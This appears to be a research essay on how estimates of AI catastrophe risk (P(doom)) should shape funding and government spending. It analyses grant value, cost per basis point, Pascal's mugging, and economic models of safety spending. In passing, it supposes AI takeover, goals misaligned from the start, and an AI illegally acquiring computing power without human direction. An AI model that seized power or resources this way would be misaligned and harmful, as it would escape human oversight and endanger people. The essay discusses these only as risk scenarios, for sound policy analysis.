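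Some evidence might even make people disagree more. If a new AI model finds thousands of serious software flaws, one person may conclude that AI is getting out of control, while another concludes that companies can now fix the flaws. The essay also objects to definitions that depend on permanent loss. Nobody can confirm in a limited time that a loss is permanent, because humanity might recover later. Asking about extinction, or about who holds power on a particular date, avoids this second problem.

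In a discussion of the essay, a reader asked whether the inhabitants of a planet that had never been hit by a meteor would be wrong to predict disaster when they saw a Moon-sized one approaching. The reader thought that algorithms, economics and politics provide plenty of evidence about AI too. The essay's author replied that the inhabitants would understand meteors, while the mechanism of an AI catastrophe is in dispute. This is a good reason to distrust precise figures, but it doesn't show that evidence about AI is useless, because rival theories sometimes predict different things. Hubinger, for instance, became less worried about one route to misalignment after seeing how models had turned out.

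The essay's remedy is for rivals to agree in advance on an event that would have to come before a catastrophe, and on how they would change their minds if it happened. One such event would be an AI system acquiring $100 million of computing power illegally and without human direction. Forecasters in the biological study have already done something similar by saying beforehand what a virology test or a laboratory trial would mean for the risk.

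Experts' estimates are hard to verify even for smaller, better-defined risks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), based on a workshop, calls checking such estimates against real outcomes "a key unresolved challenge". It also notes that groups of human experts disagree, so even the human benchmark is uncertain. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) compared two panels of human experts with panels of experts simulated by AI models. On the same tasks, the GPT-5.1 panel differed from one human panel by an average of 5 percentage points, less than the human panels differed from each other.

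The simulated experts also misread a conditional question. Their information sheet said that 30% of cyberattack victims pay, and that those who do pay $550,000. Asked about the amount paid, four out of five simulated experts in each panel began by multiplying the two figures, which gives $165,000, although the question concerned only victims who pay. The error disappeared once the researchers stated the condition explicitly. Some of Bensinger's respondents may have made the opposite mistake, giving the risk if research is insufficient when he wanted the chance that research is insufficient and the bad outcome follows.

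The usual reply to doubts about reliability is that funders have to compare their options anyway. Someone who refuses to estimate the risk and gives everything to malaria prevention has still acted as though AI safety were a worse use of the money. That judgement may be right, but an explicit estimate at least lets other people see and criticise it.

This reply justifies making estimates, but not trusting them to the nearest percentage point. Often it is best to check whether a decision changes across the range of reasonable figures. The 2026 essay notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom did this in a paper on when to build superintelligence, using every P(doom) from 1% to 99%. If two safety projects cost the same and one removes twice as large a share of the risk, that one is the better choice at any baseline, provided the shares don't depend on the baseline. But comparing either project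 with malaria prevention requires an estimate of the risk's size, and 1% could lead to a very different decision from 50%. The standard of proof should also depend on who is deciding, because a donor can reasonably act on a hunch, while a government that wants to restrict companies owes them reasons they can examine.

### A model questionnaire

A questionnaire that separated the two parts of P(doom) could begin with four definitions.

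- **Catastrophe:** by the end of 2050, AI systems or people using them have killed at least 90% of humanity, or AI systems control every major government against people's wishes.
- **Frozen effort:** from January 2027, spending and staff for AI safety stay at their 2026 levels, and governments add no new rules.
- **Programme:** spending on AI safety rises tenfold by 2030, and the United States and China jointly limit the training of the most capable AI systems until 2035.
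- **Cause:** frozen effort or the programme comes about through an election decided on other issues, so that it reveals nothing about how dangerous AI is.

Respondents would then answer six questions, giving their own reading of the evidence before they see anyone else's.

1. How likely is a catastrophe, allowing for everything you expect people to do?
2. How likely would it be with frozen effort?
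3. How likely would it be with the programme?
4. How likely is frozen effort, how likely is the programme, and how likely is anything else?
5. If a donor gave an extra $100 million to a named project next year, by how many basis points would the probability in question 1 change, given what other funders would do?
6. What could you observe in the next two years that would most change your answer to question 2 or 3, and in which direction?

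Only questions 1 and 4 are ordinary forecasts. For those two, respondents should ignore the imaginary election and consider how people are likely to behave.

The answers should be roughly consistent. Someone who says 30% with frozen effort and 10% with the programme, and who thinks frozen effort is 75% likely and the programme 25% likely, should give an overall risk of about 25%. If they say 10%, they may have misread a question, or they may expect the programme mainly in the futures where it would help most. An interviewer should ask which explanation is right before publishing the answers.

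## What does a funder need to know?

A donor deciding what to do with $100 million needs to know how much less likely a catastrophe would become if they gave the money away. In its simplest form,

value of a grant = reduction in risk caused by the extra money × value of avoiding the catastrophe − harm done.

The reduction in risk is the grant's marginal effect, which can be negative if the project might make the catastrophe more likely. The last term covers other kinds of harm, such as deaths caused by a badly written safety rule that delays a new medicine.

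This formula doesn't include P(doom). The table compares two ways to spend the $100 million on preventing catastrophes that would each kill eight billion people.

| | Larger risk | Smaller risk |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without the grant | 30% | 2% |
| Risk with the grant | 29.99% | 1.95% |
| Reduction | 1 basis point | 5 basis points |
| Cost per basis point | $100 million | $20 million |
| Expected lives saved | 800,000 | 4 million |

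If the two catastrophes would be equally bad and there is no other harm to consider, a donation toward reducing the smaller risk does five times as much good, even though the larger risk is fifteen times as likely. The donor should fund work on the larger risk only if that catastrophe would be more than five times as bad as the other.

P(doom) still affects the answer through the other terms. It limits how much a grant can reduce the risk, and it matters when the evidence about a project is given as a proportion of the risk removed. If new evidence doubled the larger risk to 60% and the grant still removed one part in 3,000 of it, the grant would reduce the risk by 2 basis points instead of 1. A widely shared high estimate may also attract other donors, who would pay for the best projects and leave less for the next donor to achieve. And if much danger remained after a grant succeeded, the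 people it saved might soon face another catastrophe, so saving them would be worth less.

### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can with limited resources, usually compare problems by three factors:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars).

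From left to right, the fractions are scale, tractability and neglectedness. The intermediate terms cancel, leaving good done per extra dollar, so the formula is true by definition. Tractability here is a marginal effect, the share of the problem that 1% more resources would solve, rather than the achievable reduction.

We can apply the formula to the two grants by assuming that others already spend $2 billion on the larger risk and $100 million on the smaller one.

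| Factor | Larger risk | Smaller risk | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale: points of risk removed by solving the whole problem | 30 | 2 | Larger, 15 to 1 |
| Tractability: share solved by 1% more spending | 0.0067% | 0.025% | Smaller, 3.75 to 1 |
| Neglectedness: increase in spending from $100 million | 5% | 100% | Smaller, 20 to 1 |
| Product: points of risk removed by the grant | 0.01 | 0.05 | Smaller, 5 to 1 |

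P(doom) is part of the scale row only, and in this case scale points to the worse grant.

Scale and tractability have to use the same definition of a solved problem. If even a perfect programme could remove only 10 of the 30 points, an evaluator might set scale at 10. The same $100 million would then solve three times as large a share of the problem, and the product would stay the same. Someone who took scale from one definition and tractability from the other would get a product that is wrong by a factor of three. The same evidence can also change both factors. A person who raises their P(doom) because alignment looks harder than they thought raises their estimate of the problem's scale, but probably lowers their estimate of its tractability.

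Funders often use the words more loosely. Open Philanthropy described tractable causes as those with "clear ways a funder could contribute to significant progress." That is a sensible way to screen causes, but it doesn't give a number to multiply by.

### The quantities to estimate

An evaluator who wants a number for one grant needs seven separate estimates. The last column gives them for an imaginary $10 million project.

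| Quantity | Question | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk | How likely is catastrophe if nobody makes any further effort? | 25% |
| Achievable reduction | How far would a full programme lower the risk? | 15 points, for $20 billion |
| Expected spending by others | How much will other people spend on the programme? | $5 billion |
| Marginal effect, before harm | How much would the next $10 million lower the risk? | 0.3 basis points |
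| Chance of other funding | Would someone else pay for this project anyway? | 40% |
| Possible harm | How could the project raise the risk? | A 10% chance of adding 1 basis point |
| Value of survival | What is lost if the catastrophe happens? | 8 billion lives, counting only people alive today |

The project's expected benefit is 0.3 basis points and its expected harm is 0.1, so its net benefit is 0.2 if it goes ahead. There is a 60% chance that it needs this donor, which reduces the donation's expected benefit to 0.12 basis points, or about 96,000 expected lives. The price is therefore about $83 million per basis point, compared with $33 million if a charity advertised the full 0.3.

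The grant still has value in the 40% of cases in which someone else would have paid, because it frees $10 million of the other funder's money. If that funder would use the money to reduce risk by a net 0.1 basis points, the donor can add 40% of that, or 0.04 basis points, to the grant's expected effect. The price per basis point then falls to about $63 million.

Baseline risk and achievable reduction help to check this calculation, although they don't appear in it. Averaged over the whole programme, each $10 million reduces the risk by 0.75 basis points. Other funders will probably choose the best projects first, so a reduction of 0.3 basis points for the next $10 million is plausible. A charity that claimed 10 basis points for the same money would have to be about thirteen times as effective as the programme's average.

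Other funders' spending can change quickly. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. If returns to the whole field's spending are logarithmic, and that spending grew as fast as Coefficient Giving's, a $10 million grant in 2026 would achieve about a sixth of what it would have achieved in 2024.

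The field may be shorter of grantmakers than of money, though. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, an appeal for new staff from inside Coefficient Giving, explains that many important gaps have attracted no good applications. Finding people to fill those gaps takes far more staff time per dollar than judging the proposals that arrive. A funder short of staff should compare projects by the risk they remove per hour of staff time as well as per dollar, and may sensibly prefer one large, simple grant to ten small ones that remove slightly more risk per dollar.

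### How much is survival worth?

Two funders who agree on every probability can still disagree about how good the future would be if humanity survived. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays for the research group Forethought, separates the two questions. What he calls Surviving is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, through extinction or permanent disempowerment, for example. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if we do survive, as a share of the best future humanity could feasibly reach. Then

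expected value of the future = Surviving × Flourishing.

MacAskill illustrates this with 80% for Surviving and 10% for Flourishing, which are close to his own views. The expected value is then 8% of the best feasible future. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large. If Surviving were 99% and Flourishing 1%, the second gain would be almost 10,000 times the first.

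No funder can solve either problem completely, so it is more useful to compare small improvements. On MacAskill's figures, one more percentage point of Flourishing is worth eight times as much as one more point of Surviving, because an improvement to surviving futures counts in the 80% of cases where we survive, while an extra surviving future is worth only 10% of the maximum. Someone who puts Surviving at 10% and Flourishing at 50% would value a point of Surviving five times as highly as a point of Flourishing. So a high P(doom) is a reason to work on survival instead of the quality of the future, but it doesn't help a funder choose between two projects that both improve the chance of survival.

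A point of Flourishing may also be much harder to gain. MacAskill thinks work on Flourishing is probably less tractable, and says this is why he puts the two kinds of work only "in the same ballpark."

He also credits the economist Philip Trammell with an argument that a grant's value depends on which futures it saves. A world that needs saving is more likely to be badly coordinated or vulnerable in the long run. If well-run futures are worth 15% of the maximum and badly run ones 5%, and the two are equally common among surviving futures, the average is 10%. A grant that saves only badly run futures is worth half what that average suggests.

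Donors who care only about people alive today can avoid most of this by counting lives. They still have to decide what a takeover would mean for survivors, because on Christiano's figures about half of takeovers leave most people alive ten years after powerful AI is built.

### What published estimates contain

The best-known estimate of what it costs to reduce existential risk comes from Open Philanthropy, which tried to work out what its last dollar would buy. According to *Thresholds #1*, the organisation wants to fund projects each year that are more cost-effective than whatever it will spend its last dollar on, and it can save the rest of its money. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the estimate, discussed it in a January 2021 podcast episode, *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021). The estimate was about $200 trillion per world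 saved, or $20 billion per basis point of risk reduction.

The $20 billion figure was for research to speed up the response to new pathogens. Open Philanthropy apparently chose this example because it seemed robust and could absorb a lot of money. Cotra considered the estimate conservative and thought work on AI was more cost-effective, so the figure is not an estimate of what reducing AI risk would cost. If only people alive today count, it works out to $25,000 per life saved, about five times what the best malaria charities need.

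A forum thread later that year, *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%*, asked how much effective altruist donors should be willing to pay for the same basis point. The poster was comfortable with $100 million, leaned toward $300 million for urgent projects, and leaned weakly against $1 billion. Another participant considered roughly $1 billion reasonable.

These are the prices people would be willing to pay for risk reduction, and they are weak evidence of what it costs. The questioner started from an unnamed project that people used to reject and now wanted to fund. Someone else arrived at $34–340 million by assuming that grants for the long-term future were 10 to 100 times as cost-effective as grants for global health, then calculating what that would imply about risk, but stressed that this was the wrong method. The two answers are fairly close, but both are based on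 opinions about grants rather than on an observed change in risk.

In September 2022 the questioner added that the numbers were "very not robust" and that the true price was more likely to be higher than lower. The questioner also worried that other people would copy the numbers. In the thread, "existential catastrophe" included any outcome that permanently destroyed at least half of the future's potential value, so the basis points cover more than extinction and takeover.

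Open Philanthropy has since become Coefficient Giving, as its *2025 Letter from the CEO* describes, and no newer public last-dollar figure for AI seems to have replaced Cotra's. The organisation is more explicit about its bar for global health. It used to require each dollar spent there to do as much good as giving about $2,000 to someone in the United States who earns $50,000 a year. In 2026 it halved that amount to $1,000, according to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*. A bar can move that far in a year even if the projects stay the same, so a price from 2021 is a poor guide to what a funder should accept now.

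Another estimate measures the effect of one more person working in AI safety in microdooms. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe, so 100 microdooms make a basis point. One more person would avert 49 microdooms, assuming that 350 people work in the field, that an ideal workforce of 100,000 would lower the risk by 20 percentage points, and that returns are logarithmic. The figure falls to about 10 if returns are linear and growing the field from 350 to 10,000 people lowers the risk by 10 percentage points.

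The answer depends almost entirely on those assumptions. The logarithmic version implies that the first 350 people have lowered the risk by about 10 percentage points, which nobody has measured. The count of 350 is also old, since GPT-4 wrote most of the code. With ten times as many people in the field, the same formula gives about 5 microdooms. One reader pointed out that two people who agree on how much a project lowers the risk each year can still differ a hundredfold in microdooms if one expects the dangerous period to last a hundred times as long.

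The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, commissioned more detailed models of programmes that encourage people to work on safety. The models measure benefits in quality-adjusted research years, which weight each year of research by the researcher's seniority and ability and the topic's relevance to safety. The table gives some of the results.

| Programme | Cost | Adjusted research years gained | Gain per $1 million |
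|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at a machine learning conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop at the same conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Prize competition | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| One year's funding for a talented scientist | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Five years' funding for a PhD student | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

The social event does well because it costs about $15 per person and the modellers assume it moves each guest's research very slightly toward safety for years afterwards. If it didn't change guests' research, the benefit would be zero. The modellers also warn that socials don't scale well, so a donor couldn't expect $1 million spent on them to produce 29,000 research years.

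These models estimate only part of the marginal effect. The modellers did not measure in basis points because that would have required strong assumptions about how research changes the final outcome. Their unit also gives no value to work by politicians or lobbyists, so a funder can use it to compare a workshop with a prize, but not to compare either with a treaty campaign.

The models also discount research by 20% for each year it is delayed, so a year of research done eight years from now is worth about a sixth of one done today. In the models, a third-year undergraduate takes roughly that long to finish a PhD. The models predate the wide use of AI agents, and a funder who now expects dangerous AI within five years should give such a student's later research almost no weight.

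In 2011, while he was at the charity evaluator GiveWell, Karnofsky warned against taking this kind of calculation literally. A very high estimate built from guesses is more likely to contain a large error than to describe an extraordinary charity, so evaluators should adjust it toward what they expect of a typical one. If a typical project reduces risk by 0.1 basis points, a model of a new project gives an estimate of 10, and the evaluator trusts the two equally on a logarithmic scale, the best estimate is 1. If the model consists mostly of guesses, the best estimate is below 1.

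### Does a high P(doom) justify funding?

*Precise P(doom) isn’t very important for prioritization or strategy* argues that once the risk of AI catastrophe this century exceeds 1%, its exact size hardly matters. The post puts nuclear war, pandemics and other existential risks below 1% each, so AI would be the most important risk at any figure above 1%. It asks readers to name a project they would reject if P(doom) were 1–10% but accept if it were 90–99%.

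A funder needs to know the baseline risk to judge projects with serious side effects. For example, a policy might remove a tenth of the AI risk but raise the chance of an equally bad nuclear war by half a percentage point. If AI risk is 1%, the policy removes 0.1 points and adds 0.5, so it does more harm than good. If AI risk is 50%, it removes 5 points and is clearly worthwhile. It breaks even at 5%. A commenter who sets priorities for a living made a similar point. They would rather have reliable, widely accepted estimates than billions of dollars for risk reduction, because budgets depend on such estimates, and so does whether an action like racing to build AI is good or bad.

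Another commenter objected that the largest risk isn't necessarily the best one to work on, since a donor has to multiply its size by the change they can make. The post's defender agreed, but argued that the starting point doesn't matter much, because cutting the risk from 10% to 1% is worth as much as cutting it from 99% to 90%. The two cuts are equally valuable because each adds 9 percentage points to the chance of survival, but the defender's reason was that both make the future ten times as valuable. That is true only of the cut from 99% to 90%, which raises the chance of survival from 1% to 10%. The cut from 10% to 1% raises it from 90% to 99%, which makes the future 1.1 times as valuable.

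A commenter in the same discussion suggested splitting P(doom) into the baseline chance of survival and the effect of sustained effort. A funder would still need to know how much difference one grant would make.

That gap is central to a dispute about Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. You hardly believe him, but he can always name a reward large enough that paying has the higher expected value. *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again*, by Balfour, describes a mugger who bases his offer on research into existential risk and humanity's long-term potential. Sceptics say AI safety charities do something similar, and supporters often reply that P(doom) is far too high for the comparison to work.

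Thornley (2026) argues in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* that this reply fails. He imagines that God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or hell. A stranger in an alley offers to rig the coin to land on heaven in exchange for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but this gives you no reason to pay, because the stranger almost certainly can't affect the coin. Your decision should depend on the probability that your action changes the result.

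Thornley still thinks an individual's chance of averting doom is high enough to act on, partly because most of his readers are within about four introductions of presidents and the heads of AI companies. This is weak evidence, because a very large number of people are just as close to those leaders, and many want something from them. These people can't all have much influence.

His critics make better arguments. One said that the question is often whether a government or society should act, rather than one person. A government can clearly do a lot about AI, so a high risk is nearly enough to answer the charge of Pascal's mugging, and Thornley accepted this. Another said that tiny contributions can add up. At $100 million per basis point, a $5,000 donation has a one-in-200-million chance of preventing the catastrophe, but 20,000 such donations would reduce the risk by a whole basis point.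 It would be odd to call each donation foolish if together they are a bargain.

The adding-up argument works only if the effects of the contributions add up. If every donation supports the same treaty and the treaty has no chance of working, 20,000 donations achieve no more than one would.

A small probability does not make an action Pascalian. Lewis (2023), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, notes that people routinely guard against one-in-a-million dangers. Pilots train for engine failures, although these cause a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million, and most people admire them for it. A funder who can buy a basis point of risk reduction is dealing with a chance a hundred times larger. But airlines can estimate their risks from millions of flights, while estimates of a grant's effect on AI risk come mostly from judgement. A sceptic can accept everything Lewis says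 about small probabilities and still doubt the charity's figure.

A project may also increase the risk. One of Thornley's readers thought that most people in the field believe some respected projects do this, but disagree about which ones. If a project has a one-in-10,000 chance of preventing catastrophe and a one-in-12,000 chance of causing it, the net reduction in risk is only one in 60,000. If either estimate is slightly off, the project could do more harm than good.

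A low P(doom) also isn't enough to decide whether to fund safety work. *You don't have to be an AI doomer to support AI safety* argues for safety work using a P(doom) of 2.76% over the next 15 years. That risk could fall by at most 276 basis points, which is far more than any single funder could hope to achieve.

### How political will changes the best grant

Some projects help mainly if companies race, while others help mainly if governments cooperate. A funder might have to choose between one project of each kind, each costing $10 million.

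| Project | Reduction if companies race | Reduction if governments cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap safeguards that a company in a hurry would adopt | 1 basis point | 0.2 basis points |
| Equipment for checking that data centres obey a treaty | 0 | 3 basis points |

If c is the chance of cooperation, the safeguards are worth 1 − 0.8c basis points and the equipment 3c. The two are equal when c is about 26%. *AI 2040* gives five authors' odds for a verified slowdown, which range from 3% to 15%, and at those odds the safeguards are the better choice. At 40%, the equipment is worth about 1.8 times as much as the safeguards. The choice depends on how likely governments are to cooperate, so two funders with the same P(doom) could easily make opposite choices.

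The funder could also try to change c. On Lifland's estimates, a verified slowdown is 47 percentage points safer than a race. If c is 10%, a $10 million campaign would match the safeguards if it made cooperation 0.02 percentage points more likely. That seems a small increase, but the campaign would need a larger one if it might provoke a backlash or if the slowdown would probably collapse anyway.

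The projects can also help each other. Governments may be more willing to sign a treaty if the equipment for verifying it already exists, so part of the equipment's value comes from raising c. A campaign that succeeds before anyone has built the equipment might produce a treaty that nobody can enforce. A small donor can reasonably take the odds of political will as given and choose whichever project is better at those odds. A funder that spends $1 billion a year probably affects those odds and should consider the projects together.

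## How much spending do economic models justify?

A government has to decide how much of a country's income to spend on preventing a catastrophe. US agencies already value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, a reduction of one basis point (0.01 percentage points) in the chance that all 340 million or so Americans die is worth about $340 billion to the United States alone. The government should be willing to fund any project that achieves this for less.

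This calculation gives no weight to foreigners or future generations. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify spending much more on preventing catastrophes. They don't think a democratic government can base its policy on the value of the distant future, because doing so would also require extreme sacrifices from people alive now.

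### Jones's model

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, imagines people who can either consume their income or use some of it to lower a one-time risk of extinction about ten years away. They should spend on safety until the last dollar costs them as much in lost consumption as it gains them in expected life. This condition can be written as

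s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life,

where s is the share of income spent on safety. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is $10 million divided by average yearly consumption of $56,000, or about 180. If the risk is 1% and effectiveness is 0.01, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so people should spend a little under 2% of their income. Jones's only support for the 0.01 is that it "seems plausible."

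His full model describes how the risk falls as spending rises:

risk = (1 − φ) × R0 + φ × R0 × e^(−α × spending).

R0 is the baseline risk and φ is the share of it that unlimited spending could remove, so φ × R0 is the achievable reduction. The last term shrinks as spending grows, at a rate set by α. Jones chooses α by asking how much of the removable risk would disappear if the country spent a year's GDP on safety. In his main case, the baseline risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable risk. The table shows his results for this case and several variations.

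| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Baseline risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Baseline risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% | 0.56% |

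Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen parameter values, including baseline risks between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, although it was zero in a third of the simulations. When he allowed baseline risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and only 13% of simulations gave zero.

### Do the costs add up?

These shares are hard to reconcile with a life valued at $10 million. In the main case, spending lowers the risk by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth about $33,000 to each American. But GDP per person is about $85,000, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years would cost each person about $134,000.

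The March 2025 version of the model seems to count the cost of one year of spending but the benefit of ten. If all ten years of cost are counted, spending 15.8% of GDP is optimal at a baseline risk of 10%, not 1%. At 1%, the optimal amount is zero. Spending a whole year's GDP would reduce the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 per person but costs $85,000. The first dollars spent would reduce risk somewhat more than the average dollar, but still not enough to justify their cost. Most of the simulations with baseline risks below 2% would also give zero.

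Jones's simpler calculation doesn't have this problem. Removing a 1% risk entirely would be worth $100,000 per person, or about 5% of GDP a year if spread over two decades. That is the most people should pay, and only if the spending eliminates the risk. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

### High risk and low effectiveness

A high baseline risk doesn't justify spending if the money achieves almost nothing. Suppose the baseline risk is 10% and half of it is removable, but spending a year's GDP would remove only 1% of the removable part. That would cost each American $85,000 for a 0.05 percentage point reduction in risk, worth $5,000. The best amount to spend on safety is then zero, even though the baseline risk is ten times as large as in Jones's main case.

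To test whether such cases justify any spending, Jones multiplies the years of spending by the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate, and then by the value of removing all that risk, measured in years of GDP. If the result is below 1, people should spend nothing. Here the result is 10 × 1% × 6, or 0.6, compared with 3 in his main case. Charging people for all ten years divides both results by ten, which puts the main case below 1 as well.

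The justified budget can also be small when spending is very effective, because a small amount removes most of the risk that can be removed. The next table uses the same kind of curve, with a baseline risk of 1%, half of it removable. It counts only American lives, spreads spending over ten years and assumes a US GDP of $29 trillion.

| Cost of the first basis point | Best spending per year | Share of GDP | Share of removable risk eliminated |
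|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $29 billion | 0.1% | 99.7% |
| $20 billion | $283 billion | 1% | 94% |
| $100 billion | $612 billion | 2.1% | 71% |
| $340 billion or more | $0 | 0% | 0% |

Open Philanthropy's estimate for research on new pathogens was $20 billion per basis point of risk reduction, while some donors on the Effective Altruism Forum had $1 billion or less in mind for existential risk. Jones's main case implies about $840 billion for the first basis point, which is more than the reduction is worth to Americans. A government that accepted his figures for baseline risk and the value of life could therefore spend nothing or hundreds of billions of dollars a year, depending on how effective it believed the spending would be.

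It's also unclear what the money would buy. Jones compares AI with Covid, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. In his *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York replied that the costs of fighting Covid were well defined, while those of reducing AI risk are less clear. He also doubted that safety spending can be separated from the pace of AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk affect both. A rule that delays a powerful model might cost the government almost nothing to enforce but do the public great harm by delaying medicines and reducing income. Jones's model leaves out that harm because it takes AI development as given.

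### Paying to remove the whole risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, divide the route to catastrophe into four steps. Let p1 be the chance that transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. Then p2 is the chance that it takes over, p3 the chance that its goals are misaligned from the start, and p4 the chance that an initially aligned system goes wrong later and can't be corrected. Each probability assumes that the steps leading to it have happened, so

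P(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4.

Someone who puts all four probabilities at 50% has a P(doom) of about 19%. Someone who is certain that transformative AI will arrive, puts takeover and early misalignment at 30% each, and puts later failure at 50% has a P(doom) of about 20%. If research could guarantee good goals at the start, reducing p3 to zero, P(doom) would fall to 12.5% for the first person but only to 15% for the second, who expects more of the danger to come from later failures.

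Growiec and Prettner ask how much risk a planner acting for all humanity would accept in return for rapid growth, and what the planner would pay to eliminate the risk. They don't estimate how much it would cost to change any of these probabilities. In their preferred case, AI raises economic growth to 30% a year and the planner discounts future welfare by 3% a year. The planner would then build transformative AI only if the chance of immediate extinction were below 0.28%.

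That limit depends heavily on how much people value becoming richer. In the preferred case, wealth can add only so much to welfare, so even enormous wealth is hardly worth a risk of extinction. If welfare instead keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner would accept a risk of up to 45%.

Growiec and Prettner calculate that, in the logarithmic case, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. With consumption growing at 30% a year, growth would make up this loss in about seven years, so people would reach each level of wealth seven years late but keep getting richer. With growth of 5% a year, the planner would still give up 71%, but making up the loss would take about 25 years.

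The planner would pay at most 87.5% of consumption to eliminate the risk, but that may not be possible at any price. By the same formula, the planner would pay up to 65% to halve the risk from 10% to 5%. If a programme could do that for 1% of consumption and no amount of money could remove the remaining 5%, the planner should spend 1%. Growiec and Prettner have no curve linking spending to risk, so they can't find the point at which more spending stops being worthwhile.

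They nevertheless conclude that the world is spending far too little on AI safety, citing an estimate of about $50 million for 2020. Their calculation shows that success would be worth vastly more than this, but their conclusion also depends on the assumption that more money would buy enough safety. That assumption is plausible, but it isn't a result of their model.

### When a higher risk makes the future worth less

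Jones's main calculation counts only people alive today, whereas many longtermists think most of the value of preventing extinction lies in later centuries. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that a high P(doom) often doesn't make prevention more valuable, even when those later centuries are counted.

Suppose each century that humanity survives is worth v and each carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is

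v × (1 − r) + v × (1 − r)² + v × (1 − r)³ + … = v × (1 − r) / r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f) × r, and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving it gains v for this century plus v × (1 − r) / r for the future beyond it, which adds up to v / r. The gain is therefore

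f × r × v / r = f × v.

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk is 20% or 2% per century. Halving a 20% risk removes ten times as many percentage points as halving a 2% risk, but the future it saves is only a tenth as long on average. A cut of one percentage point is therefore worth less when the risk is high. It is worth 0.05v at 20% per century and 0.5v at 2%, where v is the value of one century of human life.

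If centuries grow more valuable over time, prevention is worth more, but a high risk counts against it even more. Suppose value grows linearly, so that the tenth century is worth ten times as much as the first. Cutting the risk by a fraction f is then worth f × v / r, where v is the value of the first century and r is the risk per century. A 10% cut is worth 0.5 times the value of the first century if the risk is 20%, and 50 times that value if the risk is 0.2%.

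### If the danger passes

People who expect a dangerous but temporary period can reject the assumption of constant risk. Let the risk stay at r for N centuries, including this one, and then fall permanently to a lower level, L. The gain from the same proportional cut this century becomes

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × v × (1 − L) / L.

The second part is the extra chance of reaching the safe period, multiplied by the value of that period. Thorstad gives results for a 10% cut in risk when the risk during the dangerous period is 20% per century. The table shows some of these results, along with the case of a single dangerous century, all in units of v.

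| Later risk per century | 1 dangerous century | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

If the risk never fell, every entry would be 0.1. A short dangerous period can therefore make prevention hundreds or thousands of times as valuable, while a long one makes almost no difference. Thorstad compares this to having a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, a person should put a lot of effort into surviving it, but someone who faces it for a year will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

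If only one century is dangerous, the gain simplifies to f × r × v / L. The baseline risk no longer cancels, so the same proportional cut is worth ten times as much at a risk of 20% as at 2%, while a cut of one percentage point is worth the same at either level. A larger danger therefore matters more, as usually assumed, but only if a safe period follows.

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall. He considers three reasons it might: humanity could become wiser, richer societies could spend more on safety, or people could settle other planets. He finds none of them strong enough to expect a fall. Settling Mars, for example, might protect humanity from an asteroid but probably not from a hostile superintelligence. He deliberately leaves aside the possibility that AI itself will end the danger by helping civilisation manage its other risks. Many people with a high P(doom) hope for that outcome,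 so his doubts don't settle whether the risk would fall in the case of AI.

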